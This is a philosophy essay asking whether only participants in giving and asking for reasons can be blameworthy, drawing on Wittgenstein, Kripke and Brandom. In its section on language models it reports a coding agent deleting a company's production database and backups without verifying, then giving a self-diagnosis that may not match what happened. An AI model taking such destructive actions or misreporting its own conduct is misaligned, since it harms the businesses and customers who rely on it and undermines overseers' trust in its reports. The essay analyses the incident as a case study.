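# Participation in the practice of giving and asking for reasons as a condition on blameworthiness

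## The claim that only those who can answer for themselves can be blamed

An agent is blameworthy if it is a fitting target of blame for something it did. Philosophers usually say that this requires certain mental abilities, above all the ability to reason about how to act. Some add that an agent can be blameworthy only if it takes part in the everyday practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which people make claims, challenge one another, defend what they said or did, and sometimes take it back. This requirement, called the participation condition, rests on theories of what it is to follow a rule and to commit oneself to something. It has also become a practical matter since AI systems began to produce reasons for their own conduct on request.

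Consider a single harm. A car-rental firm loses its booking records, and customers who have paid arrive at the desk to find that nobody has a car for them. The loss could have come about in any of these ways:

- A faulty thermostat let the server room overheat, and the disks failed.
- A dog, trained to fetch, pulled the storage drive off its shelf.
- A three-year-old at an unattended keyboard pressed keys until the records were gone.
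- An adult colleague, in a hurry to free some disk space, deleted the records without looking at them, though she knew the firm's rule that staff must check first.
- A language model, an AI system that works with text and that the firm had connected to its computers, deleted the records just as carelessly. When the owner asked why, it produced a clear account of its mistake.

The adult is the clear case. The owner can ask her why she did not check, and her reply matters to the complaint. If a manager had told her that the files were copies, the owner has a reason to drop the complaint or take it to the manager. If she says that she could not be bothered, she makes things worse for herself. If she apologises and promises to check in future, the others can hold her to that promise. The owner cannot have this exchange with the thermostat, and simply replaces it. Scolding may well improve the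 dog, but there is no point in asking the dog what it thought justified pulling on the drive. The child and the language model are harder to place. Adults do ask small children why they did things, partly to teach them to have an answer, and the language model's replies look very much like the colleague's.

### Blame, blameworthiness and answerability

In ordinary speech all five are "to blame" for the lost records, in the sense that each caused the loss. Philosophers set this causal sense aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a ruined harbour and a cat that is to blame for a broken vase, and Brink and Nelkin (2024) add the weather that closes a road. Forgiveness shows that there is a second sense. An owner who forgives her colleague stops blaming the colleague but still believes that the colleague's action destroyed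 the records. Blame in this second sense, the one that matters here, is a response to someone for a wrong or otherwise objectionable act, attitude or character trait. Theorists disagree about whether the response is fundamentally a judgment, an emotion such as resentment, a change in one's intentions towards the person, or a protest.

Blameworthiness does not depend on whether anyone responds in this way. A criminal's accomplice may see that the crime was wrong but feel only admiration for how neatly his partner carried it out, so he judges his partner blameworthy without blaming him. People also sometimes go on blaming someone they know is innocent. And a person who deserves blame may still be able to tell a hypocritical critic to mind his own faults. Calling the colleague blameworthy is therefore a claim about her and what she did, and it can be true even if nobody blames her and nobody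 would gain by blaming her.

Answerability is a different property. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defines an answerable agent as one whom others can intelligibly ask for the reasons that, as she saw it, justified what she thought, felt or did. The colleague gives such a reason if she says that she thought the files were copies, because this tells the owner why deleting them seemed all right. If she says that she had slept badly, she gives a cause of her mistake, and a causal explanation is not an answer in this sense. A fault log might likewise explain the thermostat's failure in great detail without giving any justifying reason.

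Someone can be answerable for an act without being blameworthy for it. If the colleague had deleted the records to stop a virus from spreading to every customer's computer, the owner could still ask for her reasons, but they would clear her. Kiener applies answerability more widely than most theorists. He thinks a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck owes the parents an answer, although the driver did nothing wrong. Other theorists deny this because the accident reflects no judgment of the driver's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* also distinguishes an act for which others can reasonably expect a person to respond from an act for which she deserves blame. Under the participation condition, answerability is necessary for blameworthiness but not sufficient.

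### Useful blame and fitting blame

To call someone blameworthy is to make a claim about that person, not about whether blaming them would be useful. *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (Campbell 1951) shows with two ordinary cases that a person can be blameworthy when blame would be useless, and the reverse. Historians hold people responsible for events of the distant past, though no reproach can now affect the dead. And a sincere but muddle-headed citizen may, at great personal sacrifice, pursue a "duty" that endangers everyone else. The public has good reason to pressure him to stop, but few would call him wicked, and some would admire him.

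Forward-looking views justify blame by its good effects on later conduct. The German philosopher Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible for an act is to ask whose motives punishment or reward must influence to be effective, and that retaliation for the past has no place in this question. J. J. C. Smart held in 1961 that to blame someone is to judge the behaviour negatively and to believe that a suitable motive would have led the person to refrain. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* uses the name "optimists" for philosophers who think that blaming and punishing still have a point even if determinism is true, that is, even if earlier causes fix everything that people do. Both views suit optimists, because incentives affect choices whether or not the choices have causes. A more recent version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits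 chiefly to Manuel Vargas, justifies the practice of holding people responsible by its tendency to develop the abilities that moral agents need. Forward-looking views are in the minority. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly everyone who writes on what a person must know to be responsible takes blame to be fitting only as a response to the person or to something she has done.

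The overextension objection is that forward-looking blame would apply to anything whose behaviour someone can modify. Campbell put an early form of it to Schlick. Suppose a dog steals its master's chops. Punishing the dog may well improve its motives in future, so on Schlick's account the dog is morally responsible, which nobody believes. Schlick's account does exclude thermostats, because they have no motives. But if susceptibility to correction is what matters, it is hard to see why correction through motives should be special, since adjusting a thermostat also corrects it reliably. The same worry arises about people. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) discuss proposals to hold machines responsible where doing so serves social goals, and ask whether the same reasoning would make infants responsible too.

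The objection shows that the simple forward-looking view is missing something, but not what. Campbell thought that the dog "couldn't help it" because its act was a link in a chain of causes, whereas people ordinarily believe that a human wrongdoer could have broken the chain. Defenders of the participation condition offer a different explanation, which does not depend on whether determinism is true. The dog can learn from a scolding, but it cannot dispute the scolding, admit that it was fair or offer an excuse.

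### The argument in four steps

Stated in full, the argument for the condition is this:

1. To blame someone is to call on them to answer for breaking a norm.
2. It is fitting to call on someone in this way only if the norm binds them, and behaving in line with the norm is not enough for that.
3. A norm binds someone only if they take part in a practice in which people give reasons and ask for them.
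4. So only participants in that practice can be blameworthy.

Being blameworthy means being a fitting target of blame, so step 4 follows from the other three steps, and a critic has to reject one of them.

In Step 1, blame is a form of address. Many philosophers describe blame as a message of condemnation or a demand, but people also blame silently, and they blame the dead. Defenders of this step must therefore explain how blame can address someone when it is unspoken or the person is dead.

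Step 2 specifies "fitting" blame because anyone can shout at a thermostat, whether or not blaming it is fitting. A thermostat that switches the heating off at 20 degrees conforms to the instruction to keep the room at 20 degrees. When it fails, it falls short of a standard that belongs to its makers and buyers. The colleague, by contrast, can misapply the checking rule, appeal to it against someone else, or argue that it was never meant for old files. Explaining this difference is the problem of rule-following, over which Wittgenstein's readers have disagreed for decades.

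The argument depends mostly on step 3. Williams (2017) supports part of this step in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, where he points out that when adults hold one another responsible, they rely on an ability to give an account of what they did, to ask others for one and to reject some accounts as inadequate. Other intelligent animals return favours and retaliate for injuries, but they cannot put into words what they did and why, or what they object to in someone else's conduct. Williams therefore does not count them as responsible, though he accepts that they respond to what others do. He finds a similar thought in the work of Angela Smith, who holds that the distinctive power of a rational agent is to take a stand on what matters and to give and ask for reasons for it. He adds that an angry accusation can be a way of asking for reasons.

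So far the argument has concerned an ability, but step 3 is about a practice. One can accept that the colleague must be able to reason and still deny that she needs anyone to reason with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reflection, deliberation, decision-making and self-determination as the abilities required for blame, and a solitary thinker could apparently have them all. To defend step 3, one must show that nobody could be bound by a norm without others who can challenge how she applies it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom has gone furthest in this direction, with an account of how people keep score of one another's commitments in what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Williams goes only part of the way. He suggests that a responsible agent's abilities may partly consist in her involvement in practices of holding others responsible and taking responsibility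 herself, but he concedes that philosophers have yet to work out this connection. Without such an account, step 3 is a conjecture, though the way children acquire these abilities lends it some plausibility.

### How much participation the condition requires

The condition comes in three strengths, which are easy to run together.

The capacity version requires that a blameworthy agent be able to take part in giving and asking for reasons. A castaway who grew up among other people meets this condition even after years alone on an island, and so does a colleague who refuses to discuss what she did. This version is the least demanding and the closest to what most philosophers already accept, but it still requires the ability to respond to other people's challenges as well as the ability to deliberate.

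The participation version requires the agent to take part in the practice by making claims and standing by them, meeting objections, and withdrawing what she cannot defend. This is the version that step 3 supports as it stands. The castaway is a problem for this version. A defender will probably say that past participation counts, or that a person who argues with herself by standards she learned from others is still taking part. The three-year-old is a different problem, since she joins in before she has much of the capacity. Adults ask her why she did something, suggest an answer, and then treat the answer as hers.

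The recognition version adds that an agent is blameworthy only if other participants treat her as one of them. This has some appeal, because being answerable resembles club membership and other kinds of standing that nobody can have alone. But it also has an ugly consequence. If the firm's staff decided never again to listen to a certain colleague, and treated whatever she said as meaningless, their contempt would stop her from being blameworthy. A defender can reply that what counts is whether others *ought* to recognise her. But then something about her must explain why they ought to, and that is probably her capacity or her conduct, which brings back one of the weaker versions.

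Behdadi and Munthe reach a position close to the recognition version from a different starting point. They recommend that philosophers stop asking whether machines meet the conditions of moral agency and instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally presuppose it. They also describe what they call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some human beings who should be included, and loosening it to include them all may let in machines that should be excluded. Philosophers who keep to the older question face this problem too, since the capacity and participation versions also have to draw a line.

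### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each fragment that could come next. Software builds an answer by picking one fragment at a time and feeding the lengthened text back in. Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers so that the fragments that actually came next get higher probabilities. They then train it on examples of good replies to requests. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, human raters or other models score them, and developers adjust the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can do the scoring, and much of these systems' recent skill in long reasoning and in using software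 tools comes from this kind of training. Once a model is in use, the numbers normally stay fixed. A user's objection to an answer becomes part of the text the model works from, so it may change the next answer, but it doesn't change the network. It has no effect on a new conversation unless someone has stored it where the model can read it. When a user asks a model why it did something, the model generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its output. The explanation may draw on a record of what the model did, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it matches the process that led to the act.

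Developers can also connect a model to other software so that it can search files, run code and use login keys on a user's behalf. Such a system is called an agent, and an incident involving one provides a real counterpart to the fifth case. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Some of those firms could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. When the founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, the agent answered much as an employee might, listing the instructions it had broken and admitting that it had "guessed instead of verifying". Crane published the reply, and Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces it.

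The confession may not accurately describe what happened. In it, the agent states that nobody had asked it to delete anything, but Business Today, citing Crane, also reports that the agent had misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, warns that Crane's story relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself. He also reports that the hosting company later restored the data. A similar case followed in July, when a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live system for a test system. Antipov (2026) puts the model's report in his headline, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, where the quoted words mean "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

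An admission like that cannot settle whether the model is blameworthy. An engineer could make a thermostat display "my fault" whenever it broke down, and nobody would think better or worse of the thermostat. The colleague's admission counts for more because it commits her to something afterwards, and whether a language model can make such a commitment is a separate question. Crane questioned the agent but took his complaint to people. He wrote that the story was not about one bad agent, accused an entire industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the safeguards, and said that his company had contacted its lawyers.

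## Following a rule and merely behaving regularly

Step 2 of the argument depends on a difference between being bound by a norm, as the colleague is by the checking rule, and merely behaving in line with one, as the thermostat does. Philosophers have had great trouble saying what this difference is, though most people find it obvious. Some have argued that no fact about a person settles which rule she is following.

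### Wittgenstein's regress

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to write out series of numbers (section 185). The pupil learns to "add 2" and passes tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. It is as if he had understood the instruction to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on", which fits all his earlier answers.

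The teacher might explain that "add 2" means doing to every number exactly what the pupil did to the first one. But the pupil can take "exactly what he did" in an odd way too, and then she must explain the explanation. If people had to interpret a rule before they could apply it, they would also have to interpret the interpretation, and so on, and they could never apply the rule. In section 201 Wittgenstein turns this into a paradox. Any action accords with a given rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so there is "neither accord nor conflict here" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*). If that were right, nothing the colleague did would count as breaking the checking rule.

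In the same section, Wittgenstein goes on to conclude that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and that people display it in what they call obeying the rule or going against it. The surrounding sections hint at what this might be. He compares rules to signposts, which guide a traveller only where people have a custom of using them (section 198). He denies that just one person could have followed a rule just once in history (section 199), and he distinguishes thinking one is following a rule from following it (section 202). His readers disagree about whether these remarks answer the paradox, and about whether a custom needs more than one person.

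### 68 plus 57

Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presents Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorses neither the argument nor the solution he draws from Wittgenstein.

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, and 57 keeps the example short.) Somebody asks her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always used the word "plus" for a different function, which he calls quus:

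- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, since the two functions give the same results for small numbers. So if she used "plus" to mean quus and wants to go on using it that way, the right answer is 5.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he argues that if it is false, something about the woman must make it false. The sceptic grants that her memory is perfect and that she has access to every fact about her own mind and behaviour, so he is asking whether any fact settles what she meant, not how she knows it. Whatever she cites has to pick out addition rather than quus and show why 125 is the answer she *ought* to give.

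She might say that she learned to add by counting. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles and then y marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she has always meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items. In that case the answer is 5. This is Wittgenstein's regress again, because she has tried to fix the meaning of one rule with another. Kripke works through about ten candidates, including mental images and a special feeling of meaning plus, and rejects every one on the sceptic's behalf.

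### Why dispositions do not settle the matter

The most popular candidate is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, the woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her, and on the dispositional view, for her to mean plus was to have that disposition. The view is attractive because it covers more than the answers she actually gave and appeals only to the kind of fact that a scientist could study.

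One objection is that she has no disposition to add some numbers, because they are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can then redefine quus so that it agrees with plus wherever she has any disposition to answer, and gives 5 everywhere else. Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions have no such limits. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, though it would decay long before it arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Paul Boghossian's answer. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas a woman who could add those enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion now.

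Another objection concerns mistakes. Suppose a man always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. Anyone would say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means some other function, for which 28 is correct. Jared Warren (2020) tries to repair the view by counting only the answers people give when clear-headed, and by requiring that wrong answers become rarer as the number of questions grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a woman with this stable tendency might mean plus and be answering correctly, or might mean something like quus and be answering incorrectly, and that Warren can exclude the second possibility only by mentioning what she means. Warren could fairly reply that this assumes what he denies, that someone's meaning can differ from what her stable tendency determines. But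 his proposal still does little to explain the mistake of a man who forgets to carry even when clear-headed.

Kripke thought that nearly all the objections came down to a third one. A disposition is a fact about what someone *will* say, while meaning addition by "plus" has consequences for what she *should* say. Many philosophers now dispute this as a claim about words, arguing that "green" can apply correctly to green things without anybody being obliged to use it that way. Their doubts matter less here because step 2 is about norms of conduct. The rule about checking files is a rule about what the staff ought to do, and a prediction that the colleague will skip the check does not excuse her.

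David Lewis suggested in 1983 that the naturalness of adding might settle whether people mean adding or quadding. On his view, adding is more natural because the quadder has to change course at 57, so people mean adding unless something about them indicates otherwise. This is the most promising way to rescue the idea that a pattern can determine a rule. But Boghossian sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both properties in physics and functions in arithmetic. The woman also doesn't work out what she means by comparing how natural the alternatives are. And if Lewis is right, his solution works equally well for a pocket calculator, so it wouldn't support the idea that only people can follow rules.

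### Why a machine does not settle it either

Kripke argued that the same problem arises for a calculator, even though it never hesitates and an engineer can trace each step. He made the argument first in a long footnote to his book and then in a 1984 lecture, where he spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of the lecture.

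Every physical machine has limited memory, sometimes malfunctions and finally breaks down, so no machine gives the product of every pair of numbers. Let N be a power of ten safely larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe, and let "nultiplying" be an operation that gives the product for numbers below N and zero for all others. No machine will ever produce an output that shows it to be multiplying rather than nultiplying. We can't settle the matter by saying that the machine *would* give the right product if it did not break down, because what counts as breaking down depends on which operation it is supposed to perform. A zero for some huge pair of numbers would be a malfunction in a multiplier but the correct output for a nultiplier. An engineer who examined the wiring would find out what the machine does, but could say that it was malfunctioning only by comparing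 it with some program that it was supposed to carry out.

The designer's intentions determine what program an ordinary calculator follows, but nothing would determine this for a calculator that, as Kripke puts it, fell from the sky. Even appealing to the designer doesn't settle the matter, because what she intended depends on what she means by "multiply", and the sceptic can question that too. Jeff Buechner (2018) argues in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* that unless someone solves this problem, we may never know just what computers are.

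The argument applies to people as well as machines. A brain is also a finite physical thing that makes errors and wears out, and no human engineer designed it to carry out one program rather than another. Burgess remarks that you cannot ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. You can ask him, and he will say that he is multiplying, but that only raises the question of what makes *his* word "multiplying" mean multiplication. You can now ask a language model too, and its answer that it is multiplying raises the same question about its words. So anyone who denies that a language model follows rules needs a better reason than that its circuits and outputs fit more than one rule, because the colleague's neurons and outputs do too.

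### Written rules, regularities and Brandom's alternative

The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein looks to the people around the woman instead of a fact inside her. They may say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for easy sums. Customers can rely on a grocer who counts apples as they do, whether or not anything in his head rules out quounting. Critics reply that this solution uses the notion it was supposed to replace. If people may properly say that she means plus only under certain conditions, then they are following a rule for saying it, and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule and not a similar one.

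Robert Brandom addresses the problem in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994). He begins by rejecting two views, which he named regulism and regularism.

Regulism is the view that norms are explicit instructions and that to act correctly is to act as some instruction directs. Most people probably picture the checking rule this way, as a sentence in the staff handbook. But someone has to apply that sentence, for example by deciding whether a glance at the file name counts as checking. The firm could add a definition of "check", but then someone would have to apply the definition. Wittgenstein's regress shows that this cannot go on for ever. At some point a person must be able to apply a rule correctly without consulting another, so explicit instructions cannot be the most basic kind of norm.

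Regularism is the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. Brandom's objection to it is known as the gerrymandering argument, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a chosen result. Suppose the colleague has deleted files forty times and checked them every time except the last, when she was in a hurry. Her conduct breaks the pattern "always check", but it fits "check unless you are in a hurry" and "check the first thirty-nine times". Any finite run of behaviour fits endlessly many patterns, and for any act there is some pattern that includes it. The regularist can therefore call the fortieth deletion a mistake only if he first chooses "always check" as the regularity that matters, and the forty deletions give him no basis for that choice. Including the rest of the staff doesn't help, because their longer record also fits endlessly many patterns.

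For related reasons, Brandom rejects the view that correct behaviour is whatever the community approves. Marchettoni (2014) reports in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms* that Brandom complains that philosophers who hold this view treat the community as if it were a person. Only the members of a community literally assess anything, and they often disagree. Letting experts decide does not help, because an expert is someone with the authority to decide, and authority is itself a normative notion.

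Brandom's alternative is that the most basic norms are implicit in what people do when they treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. A new employee may learn the checking rule without opening the handbook, because the others stop her when she forgets to check and let her carry on when she remembers. In Brandom's terms, taking someone to have acted correctly, or to be bound or entitled, is a normative attitude, while actually being bound or entitled is a normative status. His central claim is that the attitudes create the statuses. He does not think the attitudes can be completely described in the language of physics, so he does not claim to have built norms out of something wholly non-normative.

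The simplest way to treat an act as incorrect is to punish it. If punishing meant only doing things such as hitting someone or withholding food, Brandom's view would be hard to tell apart from regularism, since it would describe some people behaving regularly in response to others. Brandom answers that calling a blow a punishment already implies that it is bad for the person who receives it, and "bad for" is an evaluative term. His second and more interesting answer is that many sanctions do no plain harm but change what a person may do. The firm's manager might respond to the lost records by withdrawing the colleague's permission to delete files. If she then deleted a file, even one she had checked with great care, she would be doing something she was not entitled to do, and the manager might respond by taking away another permission. Brandom calls sanctions of this kind internal. He thinks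 it possible to interpret a community in which every breach of a norm leads only to further changes in status, so that nobody could explain its norms by listing acts such as hitting or withholding food.

### Does regularity return one level up?

Marchettoni argues that none of this rules out an account in terms of dispositions. He imagines a stream of cars whose drivers sound their horns at conduct they disapprove of. An observer could list what makes each driver sound her horn. One driver, for example, does so whenever someone tries to overtake her. The observer needs no notion of right and wrong to compile this list, yet it contains every driver's attitudes.

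Internal sanctions call for a slightly longer list. In Marchettoni's second example, every member of a community must do some task from a set A. Anyone who fails gets a task from set B, anyone who fails again gets one from set C, and anyone who keeps failing suffers some plain harm. Brandom would describe each reassignment as a change in normative status. Marchettoni describes it with two layers of dispositions. First-order dispositions are tendencies to do certain tasks and to behave in certain ways towards others. Second-order dispositions are tendencies to keep track of how others perform and to adjust one's first-order dispositions in response. Taking the colleague to have lost her permission would then mean becoming disposed to stop her at the keyboard, to stop sending her requests for deletions, and so on. Marchettoni points out that Brandom himself later wrote in this way. In a 2011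 essay, Brandom says that if I take the fruit you ate to have been food, I become disposed to eat that kind of fruit when I am hungry, and he calls this a second-order disposition.

If Marchettoni is right, Brandom has only replaced regularity in conduct with regularity in how people assess it. Anandi Hattiangadi similarly concluded in 2003 that nothing in Brandom's account distinguishes it from a dispositional one, though other commentators disagree. Marchettoni argues that an engineer could in principle write out the necessary dispositions as instructions and build an automaton that had them all. A sufficiently complicated machine could then have everything that being bound by norms gives people.

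The best reply to Marchettoni is to apply the gerrymandering argument to his lists. Suppose a driver sounds her horn at a car she thinks is cutting in, then sees that it was swerving to avoid a child. She will probably feel that she was wrong to sound it. The observer's list can record that she sounded the horn and that she did not do so the next time a car swerved, but this record fits both correcting a mistake and merely changing a habit. The difference matters a great deal for blame. If the owner blames her colleague for destroying the records and later learns that a manager had told the colleague they were copies, the owner thinks her complaint was unfair when she made it, and does not merely stop being disposed to complain.

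Marchettoni accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Because each speaker has her own set of dispositions, he argues, there are no objective norms that different people share, and the paradox about rules disappears because there are no rules to generate it. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it has to give up the idea that people sometimes blame others by mistake. It also leaves only dispositions, when the aim was to explain norms. Most people will be more confident that some complaints are unfair than they are in any theory of what attitudes are.

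Still, the reply does not fully defend Brandom's account. If attitudes are more than dispositions, he has to say what more they are, and he can do so only with normative words such as "entitled" and "correct". Gideon Rosen objected in 1997 that such an account is circular. Brandom can accept the circularity, since he never promised a reduction, but he then has no neutral test that an outsider could use to tell whether a group of creatures, or machines, has normative attitudes or only behaves as if it did. Step 2 requires only that this difference exists, not that we can test for it, and the gerrymandering argument is good evidence that no record of regular behaviour could amount to having normative attitudes. In *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, Lo Presti (2020) draws the same contrast between responding reliably and being accountable to norms, and adds that the capacity to be accountable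 is not in principle unique to humans.

### Rules on a desert island

On Brandom's account, norms are social because they require at least one person to act and another to assess the act. Step 3 depends on this result, but step 2 does not establish it, since showing that a rule is more than a regularity does not show that nobody could follow a rule alone.

Imagine a woman who has lived on an island since infancy and has never met another person. Each morning she cuts a notch in a tree, and when there are seven notches she moves her fish traps. One day she notices that she has cut two notches since dawn, and fills one in with clay. We would naturally say that she made a mistake and corrected it. Kripke did not deny that someone in her position could follow rules, but he thought that when we say she does, we take her into our community and apply our own tests to her.

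Critics such as Blackburn and Colin McGinn allow the solitary rule-follower more than that. If a person's dispositions can fix what she means, as Blackburn holds, then a solitary person's can too, because other people's dispositions play no part in it. Appealing to a community wouldn't answer the sceptic anyway, since a community has also done only finitely many sums and all its members will die. McGinn points out that the sceptic assumes without argument that any fact about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind. If meaning addition by "plus" is instead a basic state of a person, with no further explanation, then the islander can be in that state by herself. Kripke called this option desperate, because it is mysterious how a state of a finite mind could contain the right answers to infinitely many questions. Boghossian replies that this mystery doesn't refute the view, and that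 Kripke would need to show there is something wrong with such states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an opposing argument, which Claudine Verheggen bases on the work of Donald Davidson. She argues that a person must be aware that she could be mistaken in order to follow a standard, and that only linguistic interaction with another person about a shared world can give her that awareness. The islander seems to be a counterexample, since the clay in the notch looks like evidence that she knows she went wrong. Someone who agrees with Verheggen could reply that the islander's behaviour fits other descriptions. Perhaps she follows a rule that allows two notches until noon, or perhaps she just didn't like the look of the second one. That is a fair use of the gerrymandering argument, but it applies to people in company too, because an observer can redescribe a dispute between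 two people about the notches in equally strange ways. A second person's disagreement does make the difference between seeming right and being right much easier to see, but it has not been shown that the difference depends on it.

### McDowell's dissent

John McDowell thinks the whole search began with an error. In a 1984 paper, he argues that Wittgenstein meant the paradox of section 201 to expose a misunderstanding. The sceptic assumes that whatever a person has in mind when she understands a rule can guide her only once she has interpreted it, like a mark on paper. Anyone who grants this assumption cannot escape the regress, so McDowell advises us not to grant it. When the woman who learned arithmetic at school hears "68 plus 57", she understands that she is being asked for 125, without first choosing an interpretation. Barry Stroud similarly thinks there are no facts of the kind the sceptic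 demands, which someone could recognise without already understanding a language and which would enable her to understand one.

Boghossian argues that when someone follows a rule, the rule should explain and justify what she does, so it seems that she must infer from the rule what it requires of her in the case at hand. But inferring itself involves following rules, so she would need another inference to make that one, and so on. Alexander Miller, defending McDowell, answers that no inference has to come between accepting a rule and applying it, because her training in a practice of following rules of that kind enables her to apply it directly.

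The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. A person can give up the picture of marks awaiting interpretation and still wonder what makes 125 correct and 5 incorrect, and telling her that the question comes from a confused frame of mind does not obviously answer it. McDowell's followers may be satisfied with that reply. For step 2, McDowell's view is in one way the most convenient, because it lets us say without further justification that the colleague was bound by the checking rule and the thermostat was not. It helps less with harder cases, such as dogs and language models. Miller's account depends on training in a practice, but trainers also shape what dogs do, and developers shape what language models do. According to Miller, the colleague's training is different because it introduces her to a custom of following rules, a notion he holds that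 philosophy cannot explain in simpler terms.

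## How participants keep score of commitments and entitlements

Miller leaves the custom of following rules unexplained. In the later chapters of *Making It Explicit*, however, Brandom describes one such custom, the practice of making and defending claims, in great detail. His description combines an idea from Wilfrid Sellars with one from David Lewis.

### From the space of reasons to a score

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that when we say somebody knows something, we place her state in the space of reasons, of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it as a psychologist would. Suppose a colleague says "the server is hot" whenever its temperature passes 60 degrees. An observer could record this tendency without crediting her with any knowledge. Saying that she knows the server is hot implies that she could justify the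 claim, perhaps by saying that she has just touched the casing and can tell hot metal from cold.

Sellars's metaphor of a space suggests that every claim has a position, which depends on what supports it and what it supports, but it does not explain how these positions change when somebody speaks. Lewis's "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979) offers a model of such changes by comparing conversation to baseball. At any moment a baseball game has a score, which in Lewis's broad sense includes the balls and strikes as well as the runs. The score determines which moves are correct, and each move changes the score. The score of a conversation includes what the speakers take for granted and how precisely they are talking. "France is hexagonal" may be acceptable in casual talk, but not once someone has insisted on exact shapes. Unlike the score in baseball, the score of a conversation tends to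 adjust to make a move correct. A batter who walks to first base after three balls does not make three balls enough for a walk, but if a woman mentions her sister to people who didn't know she had one, they usually just start taking it for granted that she does.

Brandom kept the idea that speaking changes a score, but his score consists of commitments and entitlements, and each participant keeps their own score for everyone, including themselves. He calls this deontic scorekeeping ("deontic" means having to do with duties and permissions). Linglib, a collection of linguistic theories written as computer code, contrasts this with Robert Stalnaker's model, in which speakers add what they assert to a common stock of assumptions. Brandom's model doesn't need a common stock, because one listener may take a speaker to be committed to something while another does not. Stalnaker's model also has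 nothing that corresponds to entitlement.

In *A deontic-pragmatic interpretation of obligationes*, Dutilh Novaes (2010) explains that a speaker who makes a claim commits herself to defending it and to everything that follows from it. Dutilh Novaes finds a forerunner of Brandom's game in *obligationes*, a kind of disputation that medieval logicians practised. One player accepted a starting sentence, often a false one, and then had to grant whatever followed from it and deny whatever conflicted with it, while his opponent tried to lead him into contradiction. The exercise tested how well he managed his commitments but not whether he was entitled to them, because nobody expected him to have grounds for the starting sentence.

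In Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons, people expect grounds for commitments, and a person is entitled to a commitment if she is justified in holding it. Commitment and entitlement can occur separately. A gambler who announces that his horse will win is committed to the claim but probably not entitled to it. A juror who has heard conclusive evidence but has not made up her mind is entitled to a verdict she is not yet committed to.

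### The rules for keeping score

To keep score, a participant has to know which claims go together. Wanderer, in *An I without a You*, sorts the connections into three kinds:

- Some claims commit a speaker to others. If she says that the backup finished at noon, she is committed to its having started before noon.
- Some claims entitle a speaker to others without committing her to them. If the program has reported success, she may conclude that the backup worked, but she may also wait until she has tested it.
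- Some claims are incompatible, so that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. "The backup is complete" and "half the records are still uncopied" are incompatible.

Most of these connections do not depend on formal logic. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, gives Sellars's example of someone who infers from the rain that the streets will be wet. Sellars and Brandom think the inference is good as it stands, because of what "rain" and "wet" mean, though a logician might say that it leaves out the premise "if it is raining, the streets will be wet". On their view, that premise puts into words an inference she could already make. So a participant needs to be able to tell what follows from what, but does not need a theory of it.

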